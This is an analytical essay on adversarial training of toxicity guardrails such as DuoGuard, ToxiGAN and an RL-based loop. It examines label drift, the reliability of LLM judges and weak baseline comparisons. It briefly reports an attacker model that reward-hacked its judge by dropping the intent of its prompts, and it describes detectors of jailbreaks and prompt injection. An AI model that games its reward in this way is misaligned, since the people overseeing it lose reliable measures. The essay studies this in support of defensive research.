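### Two rounds and one trained generator

The theorem describes a limit that the players approach over many rounds, but Deng and colleagues show classifiers only from rounds 0, 1 and 2. According to their algorithm, the texts in round 1 come from the initial generator, which has not yet had any adversarial training. The first DPO update comes at the end of round 1, so it affects only the texts of round 2. The second comes after the last classifier has finished training, so it affects none of the classifiers shown.

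The generator's adaptation to the classifier therefore affects only one step, from round 1 to round 2. The step from round 0 to round 1 samples from a fixed generator and keeps the texts the classifier gets wrong, which a developer could do without any game. Any improvement in round 1 is evidence that synthetic data and selecting errors help, but not that training the generator does.

Two rounds are too few to tell whether the players are converging or cycling. A cycle would look like progress at first, since it takes several rounds to see a classifier return to an earlier state.

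If each of the 1,700 small steps from the previous section took as long as a DuoGuard round, halving the divergence from equilibrium would take about 14 years. A practical version would need to use far smaller batches of text and update both models after each one.

In each round, a training run replaces each exact best response. The researchers update all the classifier's weights over two passes through its data. Deng and colleagues retrain it from scratch for stability. This also fits the theory better than continuing from the previous weights, because a best response depends only on the opponent and not on the player's own past. But a network trained on samples only approximates its best response, and the convergence proof doesn't cover how such errors add up.

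### Ilin and colleagues' reinforcement-learning loop

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game, built at Apple, that trains the generator by reinforcement learning. The classifier is a language model with 300 million parameters, and the generator is an earlier Dolphin model with seven billion.

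The loop starts without any adversarial reward. The researchers train the classifier on labelled prompts and calculate its log loss on each. They discard the 20% with the highest loss as likely outliers. From the rest, they keep the prompts whose loss is above the average for the whole dataset. They call these "hard but learnable". The generator trains on this selection by ordinary imitation and writes 10,000 new prompts, and the classifier trains further on those.

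DuoGuard has no such upper limit. Any text that passes the filters and that the classifier gets wrong goes into the training set, however confident the classifier was. Ilin and colleagues' cut-off loses some of the most informative prompts, but it probably also removes many with wrong labels. They chose 20% as a rule of thumb.

In the second stage, the classifier's log loss becomes the generator's reward. The researchers train the generator with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a batch of texts and shifts probability towards those whose reward is above the batch average. The classifier stays fixed during this stage. Afterwards, the generator writes another 10,000 prompts, the classifier trains on them, and the cycle can start again.

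| | Theory | DuoGuard | Ilin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator starts from | a seed and its label | a seed and its label | an instruction to write a safe or an unsafe prompt |
| Generator's reward | log loss | whether the verdict was wrong | log loss, rescaled within each batch |
| KL penalty measured from | the reference generator | the reference generator | the previous round's generator |
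| Generator learns from | every possible text | texts written before its update | texts written during its update |
| Classifier's update | best response to the latest generator | retraining on seeds and all errors so far | further training on 10,000 new prompts |

The graded reward is closer to the theory than DuoGuard's yes-or-no preferences, but GRPO rescales it by subtracting the batch's average from each loss and dividing by the standard deviation. In a batch of two texts, losses of 0.01 and 0.02 therefore give rewards of −1 and +1, the same as losses of 0.1 and 4.6. In the theory, a nearly perfect classifier puts almost no pressure on the generator to depart from the reference. With rescaling, the pressure stays just as strong, and the generator may end up being trained on meaningless differences in loss. DuoGuard avoids this problem because its generator gets no preference pairs when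 the classifier makes no mistakes.

The penalty also uses a different reference. Deng and colleagues always measure divergence from the same one, so a text's weight depends only on the latest classifier. Ilin and colleagues measure it from the previous round's generator, so the weights multiply from round to round. For example, if β is 1 with no rescaling, and the classifier gives a text's correct label a probability of one half in every round, the text's weight under the best response in DuoGuard's theory doubles in the first round and then stays the same. With the moving reference, it doubles every round, reaching 8 after three.

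As a result, the generator's weights depend on the sum of its rewards against every classifier so far, which usefully gives it some of the memory that fictitious play provides and that DuoGuard's generator lacks. But the restraint keeping it close to the original weakens with each round. After ten rounds, the generator can move as far from the original as if it had been optimized once for the average reward with a tenth of the β.

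The generator writes texts during training, and each update changes what it writes next, so it can find weaknesses in the classifier that no fixed collection of pairs contains. This also makes it more likely to collapse. When Ilin and colleagues tried less constrained methods, including PPO, and the rewards lacked variety, the generator soon began producing repeated symbols and fragments of code. They kept GRPO, with a β of 0.01.

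Both systems freeze one player while the other trains. Paulus and colleagues instead update the attacker and defender together in AdvGame, so neither can spend a long training run exploiting a fixed opponent. Training a toxicity classifier this way would mean giving up DuoGuard's retraining from scratch, because a ten-hour run can't be repeated after every small change to the generator.

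## Keeping labels correct when the generator is rewarded for errors

The generator can get a larger reward by writing a text that no longer matches its label than by finding a real weakness in the classifier. Suppose it rewrites a toxic seed as a harmless text, and the classifier correctly gives that text a 0.99 probability of being benign. The text keeps the seed's "toxic" label, so the generator's reward, which is the log loss, is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. A rewrite that is still toxic but has a toxicity score of only 0.3 gives a reward of −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. With β at 1, the generator's best response multiplies the probability of the harmless text by 100 and that of the toxic text by 3.3.

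### What label drift does to the classifier

The classifier then trains on wrong labels. Suppose the reference generator in the three-text game sometimes makes mistakes, and turns a toxic seed into A 75% of the time, B 20% and C, the plainly benign text, 5%. If the classifier scores A at 0.99, B at 1/3 and C at 0.01, and β is 1, the generator's best response turns 79% of toxic seeds into C. The classifier's best response to that generator is to score C at 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 it now flags a harmless text. If benign seeds drift into abuse, the abuse is still labeled "benign", and the classifier learns to let abuse through.

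Label drift becomes a bigger problem as the classifier improves, even if the generator never changes. Suppose 5% of the rewrites of toxic seeds have become harmless and the classifier correctly calls all of them benign. If it also misses 10% of the truly toxic rewrites, about a third of its apparent errors come from wrong labels. Once it misses only 2%, over 70% of them do. Michel and colleagues avoided this by reweighting real texts, which keep their original labels.

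*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* reports drift during training. At first, the attacker's reward was only its success rate against a chatbot. The reward kept rising while the attacker's prompts gradually lost the intent of the original requests. For example, the attacker turned a request for a social security number into a prompt that contained only rules for formatting the reply. The paper attributes this drift to overfitting to the model that judged success.

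Drift can occur even when the generator is rewarded for text that a classifier recognises as toxic. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) trains small generators to produce different kinds of hate speech and describes how such systems tend to drift towards neutral text. To counter this, it has a language model write neutral examples and penalises the generators for producing text close to them in meaning. It alternates this penalty with training for realism because the two losses changed so differently during training that a fixed weighting was hard to tune. The method had the highest average F1 of those compared on four hate speech datasets. But text can be far from the neutral examples in meaning without being toxic.

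### DuoGuard's filters

Deng and colleagues instruct the generator to write a toxic text from a toxic seed and a safe text from a safe one, keeping the intent of the original in both cases. This makes drift less likely at the start, but training the generator on the classifier's errors can undo this effect.

A judge, which is the generator's base model without adversarial training, also rates each new text from 1 (absolutely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). A text from a benign seed is kept only if its rating is 2 or less, and one from a toxic seed only if its rating is 3 or more. The judge's weights stay fixed, so adversarial training can't change its ratings. But the judge and the generator start as the same model, so they probably share many blind spots.

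The rating prompt may also contain a mistake. It has a blank for the target language in most places, but its criterion is whether a text needs moderation "within the French language and cultural context". If the researchers ran the prompt as printed, they asked the judge to apply French norms to German and Spanish texts.

The refusal filter also protects labels. A polite refusal written from a toxic seed is an extreme case of drift, and a classifier trained on many of them would learn to flag refusals. The length limit does little to keep labels correct, since changing one word can turn an insult into a compliment.

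For training the generator, Deng and colleagues sort the eight texts from each seed into four levels:

| Level | Fools the classifier | Rating fits the seed's label | Role in DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Preferred |
| 2 | No | Yes | Dispreferred |
| 3 | Yes | No | Dispreferred, if the seed has no level 2 text |
| 4 | No | No | None |

A text must pass the judge to be preferred, however badly it fools the classifier.

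However, training on these levels rarely discourages drift. A drifted text that the judge catches appears in a pair only if its seed has a level 1 text and no level 2 text. If each rewrite independently has a 40% chance of being level 1, a 40% chance of being level 2 and a 20% chance of being level 3, this happens for about 1.6% of seeds. With chances of 10%, 80% and 10%, it happens for about three seeds in a million. DPO does not directly constrain the probability of texts that appear in no pair, so the generator could drift further without penalty, and the judge would then discard a growing share of its output.

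### How the judge changes the game

The judge removes texts from the generator's strategy space. From a toxic seed, the generator can use only texts that the judge rates 3 or higher, and from a benign seed, only those it rates 2 or lower. If the judge is fixed, this restriction doesn't prevent an equilibrium from existing, because the average of two permitted distributions is also permitted.

The judge also determines the labels of ambiguous texts. If it always gives B a rating of 3, copies of B from toxic seeds stay in the training set and copies from benign seeds drop out, so the posterior for B rises from 1/3 to 1. Whenever a text always gets the same rating, only copies from one kind of seed can stay, and the judge's rating therefore determines the text's label. A classifier that copied the judge perfectly would then have no loss on generated texts, and the generator would have no errors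 to exploit. In practice some ambiguity probably remains, because a language model's ratings can vary from run to run and Deng and colleagues required only a rough match.

The classifier learns the judge's mistakes along with its correct ratings. If the judge wrongly rates a harmless text as 3, the text is kept only when it comes from a toxic seed, so every generated copy that is kept is wrongly labeled toxic. A good classifier will call the text benign, which counts as an error and rewards the generator. The generator is then rewarded most for texts that the judge misrates and the classifier gets right.

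Rejecting most drifted texts doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one in ten of a large group of harmless texts written from toxic seeds. In the earlier example, harmless texts then make up 27% of the generator's best response to toxic seeds, down from 79% without a judge. The share falls by less than 90% because the generator writes the texts that the judge accepts more often.

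### How often adversarial texts lose their toxicity

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025), in *TaeBench*, ran 25 automated attacks on toxic tweets and Wikipedia comments. Each attack changes characters or words in a text until a toxicity classifier calls it benign. The attacks produced 936,742 texts, which the researchers passed through a series of filters. People checked a random sample of 200 texts at each stage:

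| Stage | Texts left | Share of original | Toxic, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 936,742 | 100% | 88.5% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 50.7% | 88.8% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 45.4% | 88.7% |
| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 42.9% | 88.0% |
| Apparently harmless text removed | 264,672 | 28.3% | 94.2% |

Before filtering, about one text in nine was no longer toxic, and the first three filters didn't change that share. The last filter kept a text only if two models classified it as toxic. One was a prompted language model with 76% accuracy, and the other was a smaller classifier trained on about 2,600 human-labelled texts.

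That filter roughly halved the share of harmless texts, but the table implies that about 104,000 of the 137,000 texts it removed were toxic and should have been kept. The estimate is rough because it comes from samples of 200, but the loss is clearly large. The filter probably removed many of the subtlest toxic texts, since those are hard for its own models to classify too.

Filtering made little difference to the classifiers that Zhu and colleagues trained, so a classifier can evidently tolerate some wrong labels. One missed 75.0% of the filtered test attacks before adversarial training. Training on unfiltered attacks cut this to 16.6%, and training on the same number of filtered ones cut it to 14.6%. Another classifier missed 22.9% after training on unfiltered attacks and 23.3% after training on filtered ones.

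Labels are harder to keep correct when the generator plays a repeated game. Most of the texts in TaeBench came from attacks that changed less than a tenth of the words, while DuoGuard's generator writes a whole new text. The attacks also didn't learn from one round to the next, so rewards couldn't steer them toward texts that no longer matched their labels.

*ToxSyn-PT* (2025) used a language model to write toxic and neutral Portuguese texts without rewarding it for fooling a classifier. Human annotators changed about 6% of the toxicity labels. The two tasks differ too much to attribute the gap between 6% and TaeBench's 11% to the adversarial goal.

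### ToxiGen

An earlier project, *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), came closer to DuoGuard's set-up. GPT-3 wrote new texts from prompts containing examples of toxic or benign statements about minority groups. For part of the dataset, a classifier also influenced its choice of words through a method called ALICE, which scores each possible next word by combining the language model's probability with the classifier's. With a toxic prompt, ALICE favours words that make the classifier more likely to call the text benign.

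The problem is that a developer could use the same steering to make a language model less toxic. The researchers generated one text with ALICE and one without it from each of 125 prompts, 62 of them toxic. For the toxic prompts, people rated 67.7% of the texts generated without ALICE as toxic, but only 40.3% of those generated with it. Texts from benign prompts kept their label much more often, at 95.2% without ALICE and 92.1% with it.

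A larger sample of 8,960 texts gave the opposite result for toxic prompts. With ALICE, 66.9% of the texts from toxic prompts were toxic, compared with 57.9% without it. The prompts in this sample weren't matched, so the smaller comparison is the fairer test of ALICE. Still, the disagreement leaves the size of its effect uncertain. In both samples, about a third or more of the texts from toxic prompts were not clearly toxic.

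Hartvigsen and colleagues still trained classifiers on the prompts' labels, and the classifiers got better at detecting abuse written by people. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random benign one. For one classifier, HateBERT, it rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on one dataset and from 0.47 to 0.66 on another.

A likely reason is that correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones. Judging by the larger sample, about 30% of the texts that people didn't rate as toxic had come from toxic prompts. A classifier trained on these labels may score harmless texts too high, but it can still tell most of them from toxic ones. In the three-text game with drift, by contrast, the generator's best response made most of C's labels wrong.

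### How often judges are wrong

Recent language models still make many mistakes as judges of toxicity. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested GPT-5-mini on about 7,800 machine-written texts with human labels. It disagreed with the human label on 13.6% of them, and it called harmless texts hateful (748) more often than it called hateful texts harmless (270). It also disagreed with people on 12.4% of 900 newly generated texts.

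From these figures, the judge would wrongly pass about 18% of harmless texts as hateful. Suppose it screened 1,000 rewrites of toxic seeds, 100 of which had become harmless, and the classifier labeled 95% of each kind correctly. Without the judge, 95 of the classifier's 140 apparent errors would be wrong labels, or 68%. With the judge, about 17 of 58 would be, or 29%. This assumes that the judge and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. If the judge also misses the subtle abuse that the classifier misses, it discards more of the useful texts and the share of wrong labels rises. DuoGuard's judge is an older model with eight billion parameters, so it may well be less accurate than GPT-5-mini.

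The errors also varied by group. The judge's F1 was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people, but 0.96 for texts about Christians. If the errors on the first two groups are mostly false alarms, as they are overall, a filter based on this judge would discard many harmless texts about those groups. A classifier needs such texts to learn not to flag every mention of a minority.

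A judge can be accurate on average and still be unreliable on individual texts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 120 versions of a toxicity judge, using ten models with different prompts and rating scales. Fifteen people had rated each of the 521 test sentences from 1 to 7. The judges' average ratings differed from the human average by 0.16 points, but 83% of the judges were off by more than half a point on a typical sentence. DuoGuard's filter applies a cutoff to each text, so errors on individual texts matter more than the average.

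Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that whether a judge rated too high or too low depended mainly on the model. Detailed prompts with examples brought toxicity ratings closer to people's, whereas DuoGuard's rating prompt has no examples and defines only the two ends of the scale. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation by 35%, so a panel is better than a single judge, but its members can still share a bias. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models that rated the harmfulness of stereotypes agreed with one another more than human raters did.

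Translation adds another source of error, and DuoGuard relies on its judge mostly for texts in French, German and Spanish. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges rate the same chatbot answers in six languages, including French. They measured each judge's consistency across the languages with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the judges rated whether answers about violence and other overt harms were safe, their alphas ranged from 0.37 to 0.80.

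Judges do worst on the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with thousands of human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance on chatbot answers produced by attacks. Attacks that used a judge to choose or improve their outputs tended to find harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged as harmful. The study's texts were harder to judge than average because another automated judge had already flagged all of them as harmful. But the texts that reach DuoGuard's classifier from toxic seeds have been through the same kind of selection.

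### Texts without an agreed label

People often disagree about toxicity too, so some texts have no correct label for the generator to preserve. The fifteen raters in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study agreed less on toxicity (alpha 0.68) than on whether a sentence was positive or negative (0.86). In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), alpha was 0.56 even after the annotators had three rounds of training. The three annotators in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) shared a detailed codebook and reached 0.69 on a similar measure before they discussed their differences. For ToxiGen, all three raters agreed on only 55% of texts.

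More careful annotation would resolve only part of this. *ToxiREX* (2026) asked annotators why they had disagreed about toxic comments. After they had corrected errors and set aside compatible answers, most remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment, which the annotators accepted as valid. *ToxiFrench* (2025) estimates from its annotators' agreement that no classifier could be right about more than roughly 90% of its French comments. Its main annotator answered "maybe" for nearly 10% of them.

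DuoGuard's instructions call for ambiguous texts like these, but the filter gives each one a definite label. A text that half of readers would find threatening enters the training set as toxic if the judge rates it 3, so the classifier cannot learn that readers disagree.

Developers could instead replace the seed's label with the judge's estimate of how likely people are to call the text toxic. The generator's reward would be the KL divergence between that estimate and the classifier's score. For the harmless rewrite at the start of this section, with a classifier score of 0.01 and a judge's estimate of 0.02, the reward would fall from 4.6 to 0.004. A toxic text with a classifier score of 0.3 and a judge's estimate of 0.95 would still earn 0.96. An ambiguous text would earn nothing if the classifier's score matched the judge's intermediate estimate. The method is only as good as the judge's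 estimates, and training would still push the generator toward texts where those estimates are wrong.

People would therefore still need to check some of the generated texts. Deng and colleagues report no human check of DuoGuard's synthetic labels. Checking a random sample of 200 texts per language, the size Zhu and colleagues used at each stage, would measure a label error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points. Repeating the check every round would show whether the generator was learning to produce texts that don't match their labels.

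## What the experiments measured

DuoGuard's classifier has half a billion parameters and a higher average F1 than guardrails 16 times its size. But Deng and colleagues tested it only on fixed collections of text, and they never trained a comparison classifier on an equal amount of synthetic text chosen without regard to the classifier's errors. Their scores are good evidence that the whole recipe produces a useful guardrail, but much weaker evidence that the guardrail is useful because of the game.

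### F1 on six benchmarks

The tests cover English, French, German and Spanish. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot. OpenAI Moderation is a set of texts labelled under OpenAI's content categories. BeaverTails, the collection of questions and answers that supplied some of the seeds, also has a test set. RTP-LX and XSafety were already multilingual, and Deng and colleagues translated the other four from English.

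The table gives F1 in percent for DuoGuard and two sizes of LlamaGuard3, a guardrail from Meta:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard, English | LlamaGuard3 8B, English | LlamaGuard3 1B, English | DuoGuard, German | LlamaGuard3 8B, German | LlamaGuard3 1B, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | 43.4 | 75.8 | 82.9 | 43.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | 36.8 | 65.9 | 78.5 | 37.4 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | 22.3 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 20.9 |
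| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | 51.6 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 50.2 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 87.3 | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | 62.3 | 60.4 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 71.9 | 61.3 | 44.7 |

In English, the older LlamaGuard2 (8B) averaged 59.7 and Google's ShieldGemma (2B) averaged 43.1. A second table lists DuoGuard's averages as 71.9 in French, 72.7 in Spanish and 73.9 in German. The German figure conflicts with the German average of 71.9 given earlier, which is the correct average of the six German scores, so the second table may have the French and German figures swapped.

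DuoGuard's English lead over LlamaGuard3 (8B) is 11.5 points, and RTP-LX alone accounts for 7.2 of them. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) also reports a low RTP-LX score for the same model, 47.0 averaged over nine languages. LlamaGuard3 probably scores low because its definition of harm mainly covers crimes and other serious hazards, while RTP-LX tests for toxic language in general. DuoGuard's seed data includes several collections of abusive comments, so it learned a definition closer to the one RTP-LX uses.

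A high score on RTP-LX doesn't require an adversary either. Joshi and colleagues trained a guardrail on an English safety dataset that they had translated into eight languages and filtered. It scored 90.4 on RTP-LX across the nine languages, about the same as DuoGuard scored in English and German.

DuoGuard also had an advantage on ToxicChat and BeaverTails because its seeds include the training sets of both. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test texts, but the training and test texts still come from the same source and follow the same labelling rules, while LlamaGuard3 classifies them using its own definition of harm.

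On the three remaining benchmarks, XSTest, OpenAI Moderation and XSafety, DuoGuard averages 67.2 in English and 67.4 in German, compared with 69.3 and 66.4 for LlamaGuard3 (8B). DuoGuard is therefore about level with a model 16 times its size on these three, and its large lead over LlamaGuard3 comes from the other three benchmarks.

Other guardrails also do best on the kind of text they were trained to recognise. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares Llama Guard with a classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, at similar false alarm rates of 3.0% and 3.7%. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, the kind it was trained to recognise, while the other classifier caught 64.7%. On jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, Llama Guard's detection rate was 30.6 percentage points lower than the other classifier's.

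Two detectors trained on prompt injections, which hide instructions to a chatbot in other text, failed in opposite ways on that paper's data. One wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but missed every harmful request and 92% of the indirect injections. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. A good score on data similar to the training set would not have predicted either failure.

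DuoGuard scores higher in German than in English on only one benchmark, XSafety, where the difference is 12 points. This is possibly because it flags German texts more readily, which would raise F1 on a test where it otherwise misses a lot of harm and lower it on a test with many harmless texts that sound harmful. Training on misclassified texts could make it flag German more readily if most of the German errors were missed abuse. Precision and recall for each language would show whether this happened, but Deng and colleagues report only F1.

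### How strong the baselines were

DuoGuard's lead over guardrails close to its own size is even larger, at almost 30 points in English over LlamaGuard3 (1B). That baseline score may be too low. On GuardBench, an independent leaderboard, the same model averages an F1 of 70.8 over six test sets in five languages, and its lowest score on any of them is 65.9. GuardBench and DuoGuard use different test sets, so the averages aren't directly comparable, but the 25-point gap between them is large enough that the model may have run with an unsuitable prompt or settings in DuoGuard's tests.

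Discrepancies of this kind are common. *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduced all but one of the published scores for a guardrail called NemoGuard. On the remaining benchmark, NemoGuard's developers had reported an F1 of 77.5, but *DynaGuard* measured 64.5.

When a general language model does the classifying, the wording of its instructions strongly affects the results. *When Benchmarks Lie* tried four versions of the instructions on about 10,000 prompts, some harmless and some containing indirect injections. The detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, noted in its comparison of guardrails that no common standard exists for evaluating them.

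Deng and colleagues give no error bars and mark them "Not Applicable" in the paper's checklist. *DynaGuard* gives some idea of the noise because it repeated its tests of several trained guardrails. For LlamaGuard3, the standard deviation of F1 was about 0.8 points on both BeaverTails and XSTest. For ShieldGemma, it was 7.8 points on BeaverTails and 11.2 on XSTest. Rerunning LlamaGuard3 would therefore hardly change DuoGuard's 16-point lead on BeaverTails, but a single run of ShieldGemma is weak evidence of how good that model is.

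Repeating a test doesn't measure the variation between training runs. Two DuoGuard classifiers trained on the same data in a different order might differ by a point or more. That variation would not explain the largest gaps in the table, but it could explain the smaller differences between DuoGuard's own versions.

A small guardrail can also beat larger ones without adversarial training. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guardrails on 79,331 texts. A model with four billion parameters had the highest recall, 84.0%, while guardrails with 12 and 20 billion parameters had lower recall. A guardrail's training data and the definition of harm it learned can evidently matter more than its size.

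Independent assessments of DuoGuard are less favourable than its own paper. Joshi and colleagues write that it "does not provide consistent performance across benchmarks". Their main comparison includes no DuoGuard scores to support this, but the results in DuoGuard's own table are uneven. Later comparisons also evaluate the classifier that Deng and colleagues released on other benchmarks, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which test for harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards.

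### Other base models, and speed

Deng and colleagues also trained two other models on the data from the game. The table gives average F1 over the six benchmarks, with LlamaGuard3 (1B) for comparison because it has the same base as one of them:

| Model | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3, from Llama-3.2 (1B) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| DuoGuard data, Llama-3.2 (1B) | 75.7 | 74.4 | 71.7 | 71.3 |
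| DuoGuard data, Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 74.9 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| DuoGuard data, Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 76.2 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

All three models end up within a few points of one another, so the generated texts evidently did no harm, even though they were chosen because they fooled the smallest model and might have been useless to the other two. Deng and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalisation, meaning that a weaker model can guide the training of a stronger one.

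The evidence for that reading is incomplete. Each of these models also trained on about two million seed texts, and the paper has no scores for Llama-3.2 or the larger Qwen2.5 trained on the seeds alone. Most of the 30-point gap between the two Llama-3.2 guardrails could come from the seeds, or from the way LlamaGuard3 (1B) was run. Training both base models on only the seeds would show how much the synthetic texts transfer.

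DuoGuard takes 16.47 milliseconds per input, compared with 58.88 for LlamaGuard3 (8B) and 57.83 for ShieldGemma, which makes it about 3.6 and 3.5 times as fast, respectively. The paper reports a speed-up of 4.5 times, which doesn't match its own timings. DuoGuard is fast because it uses a small network that returns its probabilities in a single pass, so a classifier of the same design would be just as fast if it were trained without a generator.

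### Gains by round

The round 0 classifier, trained only on the seeds, had an average F1 of 63.3, and the average rose to 70.8 after round 1. The finished model averages about 73 over the four languages, so round 2 added between two and three points if the earlier figures cover the same languages.

The generator had not yet trained against the classifier in round 1, so its training cannot account for any of the first 7.5 points. It accounts for at most the gain in round 2, and probably less, because the classifier also had more data in that round.

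The improvement in round 1 was largest in Spanish and German. These are also the languages in which the amount of training text grew most. Combining the language shares in the paper with the 1.12 million rows of first-round data that Deng and colleagues have published gives approximate totals:

| Language | Seed texts | New texts in round 1 | Size after round 1, relative to the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
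| English | 1,680,000 | 146,000 | 1.1 times |
| French | 184,000 | 302,000 | 2.6 times |
| Spanish | 107,000 | 269,000 | 3.5 times |
| German | 93,000 | 392,000 | 5.2 times |

A classifier with five times as much German training text should get better at German, however the texts were chosen. Deng and colleagues' experiments with the seeds alone support this. They trained one classifier on the English seeds and another on the English and French seeds, and tested both on translations of OpenAI Moderation. Adding the French seeds raised the French F1 from 51.3 to 65.2.

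It also helped in the other two languages, but the paper reports the size of the gains inconsistently. The text gives gains of 7.4 points in Spanish and 12.9 in German, while scores in a figure caption imply gains of 25.9 and 27.7. By either set of figures, adding real text in one new language improved the classifier more than all of round 2 did.

Joshi and colleagues found an even larger effect. They trained two guardrails from the same base model. The one trained on the English version of their data had an average F1 of 64.2 over eight multilingual tests, and the one trained on the translated version averaged 81.7. New languages had less room to improve DuoGuard, because almost a fifth of its seeds were already in French, Spanish or German. Still, translation alone produced more than twice the improvement of DuoGuard's first round.

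They also varied the number of training languages and tested each guardrail on prompts in 17 languages. Average F1 was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. Most of the improvement came from the increase from two languages to four, and much of it was in languages that were not in the training data. DuoGuard's gains could partly come from the same effect, with new German text improving its classification of Spanish.

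### The comparison with unselected text

Deng and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of selection in an experiment that used everything the generator wrote in round 1. A classifier trained on the seeds and all the generated text had an average F1 of 64.1, only 0.8 points above the classifier trained on the seeds alone and 6.7 points below the one trained on the selected texts.

The result shows that choosing which texts to keep mattered, and it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any large quantity of synthetic text would have done as well. It is also some evidence that the language mix is not the full explanation, since the unselected text presumably included plenty of French, German and Spanish too.

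However, the selected texts had passed DuoGuard's filters as well as being ones the classifier got wrong. The paper doesn't make clear whether the unselected texts had also passed the filters. If they hadn't, the larger set contained refusals and texts with wrong labels, and removing those might account for much of the difference. Deng and colleagues partly credit the gain to "removing lower-quality samples".

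The two sets also differed in size. With eight new texts per seed, the full output would outnumber the human-written seeds by at least eight to one, so most of the classifier's training data would be easy machine-written text. A smaller random sample might have worked better than the full set for that reason alone.

An example in the paper shows how selection can favour odd writing. The generator turned a short English insult into two German sentences. One calls people arrogant idiots, and the other says roughly that stink bugs know nothing about nasty things. The classifier detected the fluent insult but missed the garbled one, so only the garbled one entered the training set. Deng and colleagues argue that such texts prepare the classifier for the messy writing of real users. They may, but machine-garbled German doesn't necessarily resemble the mistakes and slang of German speakers.

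### The missing control

Separating the possible causes would take four training sets. All the generated texts would have to pass the same filters, and the three synthetic sets would need the same number of texts for each language and label.

| Training set | What its gain over the previous row would measure |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | (starting point) |
| Seeds and random texts from the untrained generator | The effect of more text and a better mix of languages |
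| Seeds and misclassified texts from the untrained generator | The effect of choosing the classifier's errors |
| Seeds and misclassified texts from the adversarially trained generator | The effect of training the generator |

The scores Deng and colleagues report for the seeds and for the untrained generator's misclassified texts differ by 7.5 points. Neither version of their paper includes a random sample of that generator's texts, which would show how much of this gain came from using generated texts and how much from selecting the misclassified ones. Both versions also omit a repeat of round 2 with the untrained generator, which would show whether training the generator was worth the 16 hours it took per round.

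Matching the labels matters because the misclassified texts in a language can be mostly toxic. A random sample with equal numbers of toxic and benign texts would then differ from them in label balance as well as in how the texts were selected. The comparison in the table needs label balance to be constant, though developers might also want to know its effect separately.

The seeds, the first-round data and both starting models are public, so other researchers could run this experiment. The random sample would take less computing than DuoGuard's data did, because the generator could stop once it had produced enough acceptable texts, whereas DuoGuard discards most of what it generates. Several training runs per row would show whether the differences exceed the variation between runs.

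Earlier work on toxicity did include such controls. Dinan and colleagues compared their crowdworkers' attacks with the same number of ordinary offensive messages, and Michel and colleagues reweighted a fixed set of tweets, so extra text couldn't explain their gains. More recently, *ConsisGuard* (2026) explicitly examined whether a guardrail's improvement came from the proposed method or merely from adding synthetic data.

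In CultureGuard, Joshi and colleagues measured the effect of adding one component at a time. The final guardrail averages 84.2, which is 20 points above the English-only version. Translation accounts for 17.5 of those points. Adapting the examples to each culture added 1.1, synthetic jailbreaks added 0.3, and a last round of quality filtering added 1.1. If they had compared only the first and last versions, readers might have credited most of the gain to cultural adaptation, the most distinctive part of the method.

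### ToxiGAN and Ilin and colleagues' loop

ToxiGAN, the system that keeps generated hate speech away from neutral text, has stronger comparisons than DuoGuard. Li and colleagues tested it on posts from Twitter, Discord, Gab and Reddit, in datasets with three to seven categories each. They held back real toxic texts and replaced them with synthetic ones. As an upper limit, they also trained classifiers with the real texts restored.

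Most of the baselines compared with ToxiGAN add text without an adversary. One duplicates real toxic examples to reach the required number. Others swap in synonyms, translate texts into German and back, paraphrase them, or prompt large language models such as GPT-4o for new ones. One baseline, SentiGAN, does train its generators against a discriminator. ToxiGAN had the highest average F1 of the methods compared, so its advantage can't come simply from having more examples than the original dataset.

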